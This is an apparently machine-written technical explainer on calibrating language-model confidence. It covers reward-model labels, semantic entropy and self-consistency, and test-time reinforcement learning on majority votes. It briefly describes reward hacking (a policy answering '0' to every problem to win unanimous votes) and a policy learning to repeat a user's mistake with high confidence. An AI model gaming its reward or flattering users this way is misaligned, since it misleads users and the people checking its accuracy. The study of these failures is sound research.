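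Relative labels may be part of the reason. Every preference pair has one response labeled correct and one labeled incorrect, even if both are true or both are false. A running average similarly splits responses into better and worse ones, regardless of how many are right. Neither label reflects the policy's overall failure rate, even if it fails at nine out of ten problems.

Leng and colleagues also built the PPO-M loss into DPO, which needs no separate reward model. On Mistral-7B with reasoning, the average calibration error fell from 0.33 to 0.18, and AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.66. But training on the same preference pairs without confidence numbers brought the error down to 0.24, so more than half of the improvement in calibration error came from the additional preference data.

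### The comparison on TriviaQA

In Rewarding Doubt, Bani-Harouni and colleagues included both remedies among the baselines for their own method, which trains on real correctness labels.

| TriviaQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, simply asked | 0.35 | 0.59 | 63.1% |
| PPO-M | 0.33 | 0.53 | 57.5% |
| PPO-C | 0.36 | 0.54 | 52.6% |

Here the remedies look almost useless, especially next to the 0.02 that Rewarding Doubt reached. Several differences between the evaluations help explain this.

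Most importantly, the two papers used different baselines. Leng and colleagues compared each remedy with ordinary PPO from the same starting model. Bani-Harouni and colleagues compared it with Meta's Instruct model, which is more accurate on these questions. They do not explain how they produced the PPO-M and PPO-C results, so those models may differ from the Instruct model in much more than the remedy. If the error is again almost all overconfidence, average stated confidence was about 98% for the Instruct model, 90% for PPO-M and 89% for PPO-C. The models trained with the remedies were less confident but also less accurate, so the gap between confidence and accuracy stayed about the same.

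The questions and prompts also differ. TriviaQA requires short facts from memory, while most datasets in the original tests are multiple-choice. Bani-Harouni and colleagues asked for an answer and a confidence with no reasoning, which is closest to the condition where the remedies had done worst. Leng and colleagues' own averages for Llama3-8B in that condition were 0.37 for PPO-M and 0.33 for PPO-C, similar to the TriviaQA results. Rewarding Doubt also had the advantage of training on TriviaQA itself, while the remedies used general preference data.

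In the original experiments, correcting the reward model's bias reduced the overconfidence that RLHF would otherwise produce, but the remaining error on TriviaQA is large. Neither result isolates how much the stand-in label worsens calibration, because PPO-M and PPO-C also lack a proper scoring rule. A cleaner test would keep Rewarding Doubt's reward and data and replace only the label. Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest using a reward model or a language-model judge to supply the label, but did not try it.

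### Ordering confidence by preference

In *When to Trust LLMs*, Tao, Yao and colleagues (2024) had earlier tried a method similar to PPO-M. They trained a reward model to favour good responses with high confidence and bad responses with low confidence over the opposite combinations. Llama-2-7B became better calibrated but less accurate. Tao and colleagues suspect that the policy took a shortcut, since a bad response marked "0.1" scored as high as a good one marked "0.9". PPO-M avoids this by retraining a reward model that already scores good responses higher than bad ones, and that still does so after the retraining.

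Their solution, CONQORD, keeps a separate quality score Q from an ordinary reward model. A response i with stated confidence c earns

Qᵢ + 0.4 · Σⱼ (cᵢ − cⱼ)(Qᵢ − Qⱼ)

where the sum runs over the other responses. A pair adds to the reward if the response with the higher score also has the higher confidence. Raising cᵢ increases the sum exactly when Qᵢ is above the average of the others, so this is the same all-or-nothing bet as in PPO-C.

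On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, CONQORD reduced Mistral-7B's calibration error from 0.34 to 0.02, with accuracy unchanged at about 33%. But the correlation between confidence and correctness was only 0.15, so confidence did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Llama-2-13B's calibration error fell only from 0.59 to 0.49. In one of the better examples, the trained Llama model repeated the myth that people must wait 24 hours before reporting someone missing, but gave that answer a confidence of 0.

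Newer judges can supply finer labels than 0 and 1. In LoVeC, a language model with access to evidence scores each sentence. Zhang and colleagues also tried rewards based on the absolute and the squared difference between confidence and this score. Both brought confidence closer to the judge's scores, though the logarithmic reward worked better. An absolute difference does less harm here than with labels of 0 and 1, because the reward for a sentence scored 0.5 is highest when the policy states a confidence of 0.5.

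Reward-model outputs can also be used to estimate how reliable the scores are. *WildReward* (2026) uses the gap between two responses' scores to measure confidence in which one is better. After two parameters were fitted on labelled pairs, this confidence matched the reward model's accuracy to within 3 percentage points on average. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a reward model to assign probabilities to quality levels, and reports a calibration error of 0.05 on RewardBench, compared with 0.27 for Qwen-2.5-32B. A trainer could use such probabilities as fractional labels, which would represent quality more precisely but could still differ from whether a response is true.

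### When preference tracks truth

Preference is a reasonable guide to truth when one response is right, the other is wrong, and the rater can tell. It gives no information about truth when both are right and one is better written. It misleads when the rater can't check the facts and chooses the more fluent or agreeable response.

*One Bias After Another* tested five reward models, four of them recent, for such habits. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer lowered their accuracy by 22.6% on average. The researchers also attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and checked which level each reward model scored highest. The correlation between that level and correctness was at most 0.35.

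Agreement with the user was a stronger influence. When the researchers took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user, the models favoured that suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases. These experiments test reward models, so they can't show how much of the fault lies with the human raters and how much with the training that followed.

The bias against doubt is fairly easy to reduce. The researchers found the direction in each reward model's internal activations that separates hedged from direct answers, and removed it. All five models then penalized hedging less. A similar correction for confidence levels raised the correlation with correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model, but at the same strength it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. A developer would need some answers with known correctness to choose the right strength.

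No such correction worked for agreement. Reducing the reward for agreeing with wrong suggestions also reduced it for agreeing with right ones, or caused other losses. If a developer used one of these reward models as the label for confidence, the policy could learn to repeat a user's mistake and state high confidence in it. Removing the stated confidence before scoring, as PPO-C does, wouldn't prevent this, because the reward model would still be scoring an answer that agrees with the user.

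## Self-consistency as a measure of confidence

A developer who distrusts the reward model can ask the policy the same question several times and use how often its answers agree as a substitute for a correctness label. This measure, called self-consistency, needs no human raters or answer key, and it can be computed for any question, even one that nobody can answer. Its usefulness depends on how well agreement predicts correctness. That is easiest to judge while the model stays fixed, because rewarding a model for agreeing with itself changes its answers.

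### Counting answers by meaning

Suppose a model answers a question about a bridge's opening year ten times. Six answers are 1871, three are 1874 and one is 1881. The most common answer has a frequency of 0.6, which can serve directly as a confidence. Another summary is the entropy, which measures how spread out the answers are:

H = −(0.6 · log 0.6 + 0.3 · log 0.3 + 0.1 · log 0.1) ≈ 0.90

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0, and ten different answers have an entropy of log 10, or about 2.30 nats.

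Frequency is calculated for a single answer, and entropy for all the answers sampled for a question. If the user receives "1874", the frequency of that answer is 0.3, but the entropy is still 0.90. Entropy also depends on how the minority splits. When six of ten answers agree, the entropy is 0.67 if the other four match each other and 1.23 if they all differ, although the leading answer has a frequency of 0.6 in both cases. Only frequency is on the probability scale, so a developer needs it to compare agreement with accuracy or to use agreement in a calibration term.

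Matching answers are harder to count when they are sentences rather than years, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) give the example of a model that answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). The entropy over wordings is 0.94. Merging the two answers that mean Paris gives an entropy of 0.33, which they call the semantic entropy.

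In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) merge answers automatically with DeBERTa-large, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. Two answers go into the same group if each follows from the other in the context of the question. The probability of a group is the sum of the probabilities of its answers. They also tried counting the answers in each group instead, as in the bridge example. Counting worked about as well, and it can be used even when a company does not reveal its model's token probabilities.

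### What changes the figure

The sampling temperature controls how strongly the software favours likely tokens. For one-token answers, a temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. If the bridge answers have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1, these become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at 0.5. At 0.25 the leading answer reaches 0.94, although the model's information about the bridge is the same at every temperature.

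Temperature can also change which of two questions looks more certain. Suppose one question has two answers with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and another has a leading answer at 0.5 and ten rivals at 0.05 each. At a temperature of 1, the first question has higher agreement. At 0.5, the leading answer rises to 0.69 for the first question and 0.91 for the second, because squaring the second question's probabilities shrinks its small rivals much more than its leading answer.

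Temperature seems to have a modest effect on ranking. Kuhn and colleagues got their best AUROC on TriviaQA at a temperature of 0.5, because lower temperatures gave too little variety and higher ones gave less accurate answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 and found that the details of sampling made little difference. Both groups measured ranking, and calibration error should be more sensitive, since temperature shifts the answer frequencies themselves.

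Grouping can be too strict or too loose. When Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues asked Llama 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave only the year 1998 and others 1 October 1998. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the method put them in different groups and treated the model as uncertain. Asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model may alternate between two names that differ only in their last letter, C or D, and only C is right. Grouping that is too loose can count these as the same answer and miss the model's uncertainty. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of their groupings by hand and found that DeBERTa was right on 92.7% for TriviaQA and 95.5% for CoQA, a set of questions about short passages.

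The number of samples limits precision. If the true frequency of an answer is 0.6, its share of ten samples has a standard error of about 0.15, so a count of five or seven would be unsurprising. An answer that the model gives 90% of the time appears in all ten samples 35% of the time, which makes it indistinguishable from an answer the model always gives. Picking the most common answer also biases its share upward. If the model answers a yes/no question at random, with equal chances of yes and no, the more common answer takes 62% of ten samples on average, although it is right only half the time.

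Ten samples seem to be enough for ranking, and Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 often suffice. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), which introduced the method to improve answers by majority vote, reports that five or ten samples bring most of the gain in accuracy. Telling 60% from 70% requires far more samples, because the standard error is still 0.05 with 100.

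Sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, plus the grouping. Each new answer only needs to be compared with one member of each existing group. If the ten answers split into groups of six, three and one, this takes between 12 and 22 comparisons, each in both directions, instead of the 45 needed to compare every pair. In Kuhn and colleagues' setup, each comparison was faster than generating a single token with the main model. Grouping takes more computation if a large model does it, as in the later work by Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, who chose GPT-3.5 because its judgements matched those of human raters well.

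### How well agreement predicts correctness

Bani-Harouni and colleagues included self-consistency among the baselines for Rewarding Doubt. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer each TriviaQA question ten times, reasoning before each answer. They then measured the similarity of the outputs with BERTScore rather than grouping them by meaning. BERTScore compares texts using the numerical representations that a language model assigns to their words.

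| Confidence measure, TriviaQA | Uses correctness labels | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | no | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Stated confidence after reasoning | no | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Five guesses, each with a probability | no | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| Token probability | no | 0.32 | 0.78 |
| Self-consistency | no | 0.11 | 0.82 |
| Classifier on internal activations | yes | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| Rewarding Doubt | yes | 0.02 | 0.86 |

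Self-consistency was the best of the methods that use no labels, and it ranked answers as well as a classifier trained on thousands of answers marked right or wrong. Reasoning before stating a confidence helped only a little, so reasoning doesn't explain self-consistency's advantage over asking the model for its confidence. Token probability ranked answers nearly as well as self-consistency without extra samples, and asking for five guesses in a single response removed most of the calibration error.

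An ECE of 0.11 is still about five times that of the methods trained on labels. Agreement ranks answers fairly well, which is the weakest of the demands described earlier for stand-in labels, but it gives only a rough probability.

Tests on other data and models give similar rankings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues tested six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, on five datasets that included trivia, life sciences and mathematical word problems. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings. A classifier trained on 400 labelled examples per dataset reached 0.687, and it did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. Semantic entropy does not learn from labels and so cannot overfit to them, which is an advantage for open-ended questions that resemble no labelled set.

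Kuhn and colleagues' results show that agreement works because a model that lacks a fact tends to guess differently each time. When OPT-30B, a model from 2022, answered TriviaQA questions ten times each, its answers fell into an average of 1.89 groups by meaning if its answer was right and 3.89 if it was wrong. Counting the groups predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.79, close to the 0.83 of semantic entropy.

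There is also a theoretical reason to expect agreement to be calibrated in some models. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models, which have learned only to predict text, are well calibrated when confidence is measured as the share of sampled answers with the same meaning. The paper links this to the training loss. If a model gives an answer 60% of the time where the training text gives it 40% of the time, it can lower its loss by shifting some probability to other answers, so training tends to remove such gaps.

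But this mechanism matches the model to its training text, not to the world. If nine texts in ten repeat a myth, a model with the lowest possible loss repeats it in nine samples out of ten. The argument also doesn't cover reinforcement learning for correctness, which inflates agreement among samples. A developer who plans to use agreement as a confidence score therefore has a reason to measure it before that training, even though users will get the finished model.

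Agreement on the final answer also doesn't show that the rest of the response is correct. *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning* (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solve problems several times and found that the reasoning behind the majority answers was often faulty, even when the answer was right. This may not matter for a sum, but in medical or legal advice, the user may rely on the reasons as much as on the recommendation.

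### Checking long answers claim by claim

Two biographies of Rory Byrne generated by a model rarely match as whole texts, so consistency checks compare smaller pieces. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) takes one response and generates several others from the same prompt. For each sentence in the first response, a language model judges whether each of the others supports it. A "yes" counts as 0, a "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the average is the sentence's inconsistency score. If the answers for the sentence that Byrne was chief designer at Ferrari are seven "yes" and three "no", its score is 0.3.

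Other versions replace the judge with BERTScore, overlapping word sequences or questions that both texts should answer the same way. *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024), a review, explains that all of them assume a fact the model has learned should recur across its samples. The judge has to be fairly capable. A large version of GPT-3 gave a clear yes or no 98% of the time, while a smaller GPT-3 model and the original LLaMA could not do the task reliably.

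The weakness of this approach is that a text can fail to support a sentence simply by being about something else. If three of the ten biographies discuss Byrne's childhood and never mention Ferrari, the true sentence about Ferrari loses support. A minor but accurate detail would get less support than a common error.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues avoid this by turning claims back into questions. Their system splits a biography into factual claims and has a language model write questions that each claim would answer, such as "At which teams was Rory Byrne chief designer?" The original model answers each question three times. The system computes the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim, then averages it over the claim's questions. All the answers to a question address the same point, so differences between them are more likely to reflect uncertainty about the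 fact.

They tested this on biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who had a Wikipedia page but little other coverage online, and marked 150 claims as true or false by hand. Semantic entropy separated true claims from false ones better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. It also had a higher AUROC than P(True), a method that shows the model an answer and uses the probability it gives to the word "True". But when the system withheld the most doubtful 20% of claims, the remaining claims were slightly more accurate with P(True). With only 150 claims, such small differences are weak evidence that either method is better.

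The number of samples grows quickly. These biographies contained about seven claims each. If the system wrote two questions per claim and sampled three answers to each question, checking one biography would take about 42 additional answers before any grouping. In training, this check would have to be repeated for every rollout.

The method gives developers a confidence figure for claims that a web search cannot settle, including many about obscure people. It also produces a figure for questions that have no factual answer. If the model advises the 78-year-old mother to stay on her blood thinner in nine of ten answers, the 90% measures its tendency to give that advice, which could come from a bias toward recommending whatever the patient is already doing.

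### Errors that the model repeats

Agreement between samples shows how concentrated a model's answers are. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) divides uncertainty into two parts. The first is the spread of answers under a given model, which semantic entropy estimates. The second comes from not knowing which model is right, since different models could fit the same training data and give different answers. Sampling one model repeatedly provides no information about the second part.

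Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues claim to detect only what they call confabulations, meaning wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They exclude misconceptions learned from the training data, systematic errors in reasoning and falsehoods that training has rewarded.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common such steady errors are. They took a model's answer at temperature 0 and sampled 15 more at temperature 0.5. They counted a wrong first answer as a self-consistent error if all 15 others had the same meaning as the first, and as an inconsistent error otherwise. They tested five Qwen2.5 models (3 to 72 billion parameters) and four Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion) on TriviaQA and the science questions in SciQ.

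Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, and in some cases slightly more. The causes are unclear, but Tan, Sun and colleagues suggest common misconceptions in the training data or biases from later supervised training. Even if the number of self-consistent errors stays steady, they may occur on different questions. A larger model may correct some misconceptions but repeat a single wrong answer to questions where a smaller model's answers varied.

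The definition is also strict, because all 15 samples must match. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, all 15 samples will contain that answer only about 21% of the time, so many errors with high agreement count as inconsistent. The study therefore undercounts the wrong answers that self-consistency would mark as near-certain.

Tan, Sun and colleagues then tested four families of error detectors on two test sets. In one, all the wrong answers were self-consistent errors; in the other, they were all inconsistent errors. Both sets had the same number of wrong answers and the same number of correct answers. The table shows the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B.

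| Detector | SciQ, inconsistent errors | SciQ, self-consistent errors | TriviaQA, inconsistent errors | TriviaQA, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Classifier on internal activations | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy was the best label-free detector of inconsistent errors, but it ranked last on self-consistent errors, where its AUROC ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 across the four models. This result largely follows from the definition of a self-consistent error. If a model gives the same wrong answer in all 15 samples, the entropy of the next ten will usually be near zero. Some correct answers vary a little, so they look less certain than these errors.

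The results for the other detectors are more informative because none of them counts samples. Token probability and P(True) both became much weaker, which suggests that the model's outputs contain few signs of uncertainty about these answers. The classifier still had an AUROC of 0.79, so the internal activations contain some information that separates repeated errors from correct answers. However, training the classifier required correctness labels, and its AUROC fell to 0.73 on SciQ and 0.74 on TriviaQA when those labels came from the other dataset. Adding a second model's assessment of the answer improved detection of self-consistent errors in every case, because different models often repeat different mistakes.

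These figures allow a rough forecast for stronger models. AUROC is an average over wrong answers, so a detector's overall AUROC is the average of its AUROCs on each kind of error, weighted by that kind's share of the errors. With the TriviaQA figures for semantic entropy, a model whose errors are one quarter self-consistent would have an overall AUROC of about 0.82. If scaling removed two thirds of the inconsistent errors and none of the others, half of the remaining errors would be self-consistent. The AUROC would then fall to 0.72, making agreement a worse guide to the stronger model's mistakes.

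This decline did not appear in earlier studies. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues tested models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, and semantic entropy's AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81. Kuhn and colleagues found that semantic entropy's advantage over other measures grew with model size. Those models were older, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues withheld the source passages to make the questions harder, so varied guesses probably made up a larger share of the errors. Whether the decline appears in a current model depends on its mix of errors, which a developer can determine only by marking a sample of its answers.

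Using agreement as confidence also hurts calibration. Suppose a model gives the same answer every time to 700 of 1,000 questions, and 100 of those 700 answers are wrong. Its confidence would be 100% on all 700, but only 86% are right. More samples would make the estimate of agreement more precise but would not bring it closer to 86%.

### Teaching a model to state its agreement rate

Sampling ten answers to every user question is impractical for many products. A developer can instead do the sampling in advance and train the model to state the result. For each training question, the developer samples several answers, measures their agreement, and writes the figure after the answer, as in "1871. Confidence: 60%". Supervised fine-tuning on these texts teaches the model to produce the figure without repeated sampling. With 20,000 questions and ten samples each, the developer generates 200,000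 responses, after which each user question requires only one response and a few extra tokens.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues describe several methods from 2024 that build training data from self-consistency. Some add the measured confidence to the answer, while others replace low-agreement answers with refusals. SaySelf, a 2024 system by Xu, Wu and colleagues, trained models to write a reflective rationale along with the confidence. Band and colleagues applied the same idea to long text by teaching Llama 2 to hedge before they trained it with reinforcement learning.

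The trained model, or student, could give less noisy estimates than its labels. It never sees the ten samples, so it has to predict agreement from the question and its own answer. Training on thousands of questions averages out some of the noise in the individual counts.

The student cannot average out errors that are all in the same direction. If every self-consistent error is labeled 100%, the student learns to state 100% for answers of that kind. Bani-Harouni and colleagues note more generally that stated confidence trained this way can be no better than the estimates behind it. The student's stated confidence also depends on the sampling temperature used to produce the labels. The same bridge answer would be labeled 60% at a temperature of 1 and 78% at 0.5, and a user cannot tell from the number which setting produced it.

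The labels also go out of date, because they describe the model that produced the samples. If reinforcement learning later makes that model more accurate, the student may keep stating confidences that fit the old version. Measuring agreement again after the new training would fix the mismatch, but such training tends to make agreement artificially high, which would inflate the new labels.

Imitation also causes a problem because fine-tuning teaches the model which number is likely to come next, rather than which number has the smallest error. Suppose that among questions the model cannot tell apart, 60% have a label of 100% and the rest have a label of 20%. The average label is 68%, but a model that writes the most likely number will state 100%. Under a proper scoring rule applied to the same agreement figures, 68% would get the best average score.

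*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares imitation with RLCR's reward on five sets of factual questions.

| Method | Exact-match accuracy | ECE | Wrong answers with confidence above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 24.5% | 0.36 | 88.5% |
| Fine-tuned on a continuous confidence label | 21.1% | 0.23 | 7.3% |
| Fine-tuned on four confidence levels | 22.4% | 0.20 | 8.6% |
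| Trained with the reward | 27.4% | 0.04 | 3.2% |

Imitation nearly eliminated confident errors, but it reduced accuracy and left a calibration error of at least 0.20. Rescaling the base model's confidences with a single fitted parameter gave a slightly lower error of 0.19 without changing the answers. The continuous label measured word overlap with a reference answer, so it contained information about correctness that an agreement rate lacks. The comparison therefore supports using a reward over imitation when answers are known, but it doesn't show how well a student would learn its own agreement rate.

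## What happens when agreement is rewarded

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses self-consistency as the reward. The policy generates a group of rollouts for a question without a stored answer. The trainer takes the most common final answer as the label, gives a reward of 1 to every rollout that ends in that answer and 0 to the rest, and updates the policy as in ordinary RLVR. The method never uses the true answers, so it can train on the test questions, which is why it is called "test-time".

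This reward has no calibration term, but a developer could use the vote as the stand-in label in the RLCR reward. In either case, training changes the vote that serves as the label.

### A question with a wrong majority

Suppose a policy gives a particular wrong answer to a question 55% of the time and the right answer 45% of the time. In a group of five rollouts, the wrong answer wins the vote if it appears three, four or five times. The probability of this is 33.7% + 20.6% + 5.0%, or about 59%.

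If the vote is three to two for the wrong answer, the average reward is 0.6. The three wrong rollouts have an advantage of +0.4 and the two right ones −0.6, so the update makes the wrong answer more likely. In the 41% of groups where the right answer wins, the update makes the right answer more likely. On average, the wrong answer becomes more likely, so it wins later votes more often.

| Share of the wrong answer | Groups of five that elect it | Average reward | Accuracy |
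|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 59% | 0.69 | 45% |
| 0.70 | 84% | 0.75 | 30% |
| 0.90 | 99% | 0.90 | 10% |
| 0.99 | over 99.9% | 0.99 | 1% |

The reward rises as accuracy falls. Larger groups don't help, since a group of 64 selects the wrong answer 79% of the time even at the start.

Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analyse a smoother version, in which the reward for an answer is the probability that another sample agrees with it. An answer becomes more likely if its probability is above the sum of the squared probabilities, here 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505. This sum is a weighted average of the answers' probabilities, so the most likely answer is above it, except in a tie, and keeps gaining until it has all the probability. They credit the general result, that self-consistency training collapses a policy onto its initial majority answer, partly to 2025 papers by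 Huang and colleagues and by Cordero-Encinar and Duncan.

Collapse is useful when the majority is right. If the right answer had started with a probability of 0.55, the same process would have raised accuracy from 55% to nearly 100%. For a question considered alone, TTRL therefore makes one rollout as accurate as a majority vote was before training, and it makes wrong majorities permanent.

### Gains on mathematics

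Rewarding agreement can raise a model's accuracy above that of its original majority vote. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, cite Zuo and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Training raised the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 samples from 66.4% to 85.2%. The average single answer after training was also more accurate than the majority vote had been before training, so training must have corrected some wrong majorities.

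Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, compared TTRL with training on the true answers.

| Qwen2.5-7B | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.5% | 33.1% | 59.1% |
| Trained on majority votes | 22.1% | 52.3% | 80.4% |
| Trained on true answers | 62.7% | 82.6% | 90.8% |

AIME and AMC are American mathematics competitions. The last row comes from training on the true answers to the test questions, so it is a ceiling. Training on majority votes achieved about two thirds of the possible gain on MATH-500 but only about a quarter on the much harder AIME, where the untrained model's votes would often have been wrong.

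A related method, from *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025), rewards a rollout for how consistently its intermediate steps point to its own final answer rather than to the answers of other rollouts. Llama3.2-3B-Instruct reached 51.2% on MATH-500 with this reward and 51.8% with true labels.

### Agreement without accuracy

Zhang and colleagues also point out that a policy could exploit majority voting by answering "0" to every mathematics problem. Every vote would be unanimous, so every rollout would earn the full reward. GRPO would not move the policy away from this behavior, because all the rollouts in a group would have the same reward and therefore an advantage of zero.

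In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models on 1,024 questions with majority votes as the reward. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions at first, but collapsed after about 500 steps as it converged towards a single output. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which has extra mathematical pretraining, benefited from majority votes, on both mathematics and science.

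Preparation before reinforcement learning made a large difference. Rahman and colleagues continued pretraining Llama3.2-3B on about 52 billion tokens of mathematics, then fine-tuned it on worked reasoning. Training on majority votes then improved its mathematics, though it had not improved the standard Instruct version. Fine-tuning on final solutions without the reasoning didn't have this effect. They attribute the difference to whether a model's reasoning supports its answers, but better preparation would presumably also make the votes more accurate.

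Yang and colleagues tracked agreement, the share of rollouts giving the majority answer, while training Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024. Agreement rose much faster when the labels were votes than when they were true answers, without a matching rise in accuracy. Accuracy levelled off around step 125, after agreement had reached its limit.

One experiment gave less weight to questions whose rollouts contained very few different answers, and also used a better voting method. Together, these changes raised accuracy by 1.5 points on AIME, 4.2 on AMC and 1.1 on MATH-500, but most of the gap to training with true labels remained.

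### Errors that cancel across a batch

Training on majority-vote answers can correct a wrong majority because the trainer adds up the updates from a whole batch of questions and applies the sum to parameters they all share. Wilson and colleagues measured how much a question's own update contributes to the change in the model's output on that question, and found that it was below 1% in batches of 64 to 128 questions. The other questions determine nearly all of the change, so a wrong label hardly affects the model's output on its own question.

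The effect of wrong labels depends on whether they push the model in the same direction. Going from one question to 256 multiplies a shared signal by 256 but unrelated errors by only about 16, the square root of 256, because they partly cancel. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of them.

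To test the explanation, Wilson and colleagues scored the same responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base with different rewards. For each reward, they estimated how closely the direction of the average update matched the direction under true labels (1 is the same direction, 0 is unrelated and −1 is opposite).

| Reward | Wrong rewards | Match with true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| True labels, some flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
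| True labels, some flipped according to response length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| True labels, more flipped according to response length | 31.4% | −0.13 |

(The 1.01 is sampling error.) Random errors slow training without changing its direction, but errors that follow a common rule can reverse it. A misconception that affects many questions, or a habit such as answering "0", would produce errors of the second kind. This distinction fits the failures better than the overall error rate does.

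Training with true labels produced a better final model than training with majority votes, even though the directions matched at each step. After 20 steps with Qwen3-4B-Base, the accuracy of single answers on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 points with majority votes and 26.2 with true labels. The gap was larger for the accuracy of a vote over 64 samples, which rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority votes and to 84.5% with true labels. Training on votes thus mostly made single answers match the existing majority. But it also corrected the majority on 13 of 66 difficult problems where the majority had been wrong, although the model hadn't trained on any of the 66. The runs were short, and Wilson and colleagues expect errors to build up when training returns to the same questions.

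### Early lock-in

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, studied what happens when a small set of questions comes up repeatedly. They trained three models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, with up to 64 questions sharing the same parameters. They counted a question as locked in once one answer had a probability of at least 95%. In the sets they kept training on for 300 steps, none of the 1,792 locked-in answers later changed.

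When two answers start close together, chance decides between them in the first few groups. After one gets ahead, the reward widens its lead. In the simplest version of their theory, the answer that starts behind wins with probability

P(Y > g / (σ√η))

where Y is a standard normal variable, g the initial gap between the two answers' log-probabilities, η the size of the training step and σ the amount of noise in the votes. In the example with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, g is 0.20, and for groups of five σ works out at about 0.54. The right answer then has about a 12% chance of winning at a step size of 0.1, and a chance of less than 1% at 0.02. Careful training with small steps therefore makes the wrong outcome more certain.

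In real networks, however, updates to less likely answers also shift the two leading answers, and can favour one over the other. A version of the theory that accounts for this predicted which answer the network would lock into for each question. Hwang and colleagues fixed these predictions before training, and the predictions were more accurate than a statistical model fitted to the outcomes afterwards. The experiments covered only single-token answers, so it is unclear how well the predictions would work for mathematics problems that require long reasoning.

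The two accounts are compatible. With many fresh questions, errors mostly cancel and a wrong vote does little harm. If the trainer repeats the same test questions, as TTRL often does, the small push from each question accumulates and the model favors that question's majority answer more strongly.

### Bonuses for exploration

One response to collapse is to reward variety. Hwang and Hwang studied terms that encourage the policy to spread its probability over many answers. They found that a strong enough term keeps a spread-out policy spread out, but the policy still collapses if the term is too weak. For some methods, the outcome at intermediate strengths depends on how concentrated the policy was at the start. Raising the sampling temperature changes only how fast the policy collapses.

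The size of the bonus needed to prevent collapse also depends on when it is added. GRPO usually divides the rewards in a group by their standard deviation, which becomes small as the answers converge. In the paper's model, a bonus for rare answers added before this division prevents collapse if its weight is above 1/log(G − 1), where G is the group size. This threshold is about 0.37 for groups of 16. A bonus added after the division must be two to three times as large.

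In tests with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500, placing the bonus before the division prevented collapse and increased the number of problems with at least one correct answer among 32 samples. But single answers were less accurate than under plain TTRL, because a policy that explores puts less probability on its best answer.

Exploration does not correct a wrong majority. Hwang and Hwang prove that an exploration term that treats all answers alike leaves their ranking by probability unchanged, so a wrong answer with probability 0.55 stays ahead of the right one with probability 0.45. The right answer still appears among the samples, but selecting it requires a method other than voting.

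### What happens to the confidence

Once a policy always gives the same answer to a given question, its agreement is 100% whether that answer is right or wrong. If 70% of its answers are right, using agreement as confidence gives a calibration error of 0.30 and an AUROC of 0.50. Agreement then carries no information about which answers are wrong, even if it did before training.

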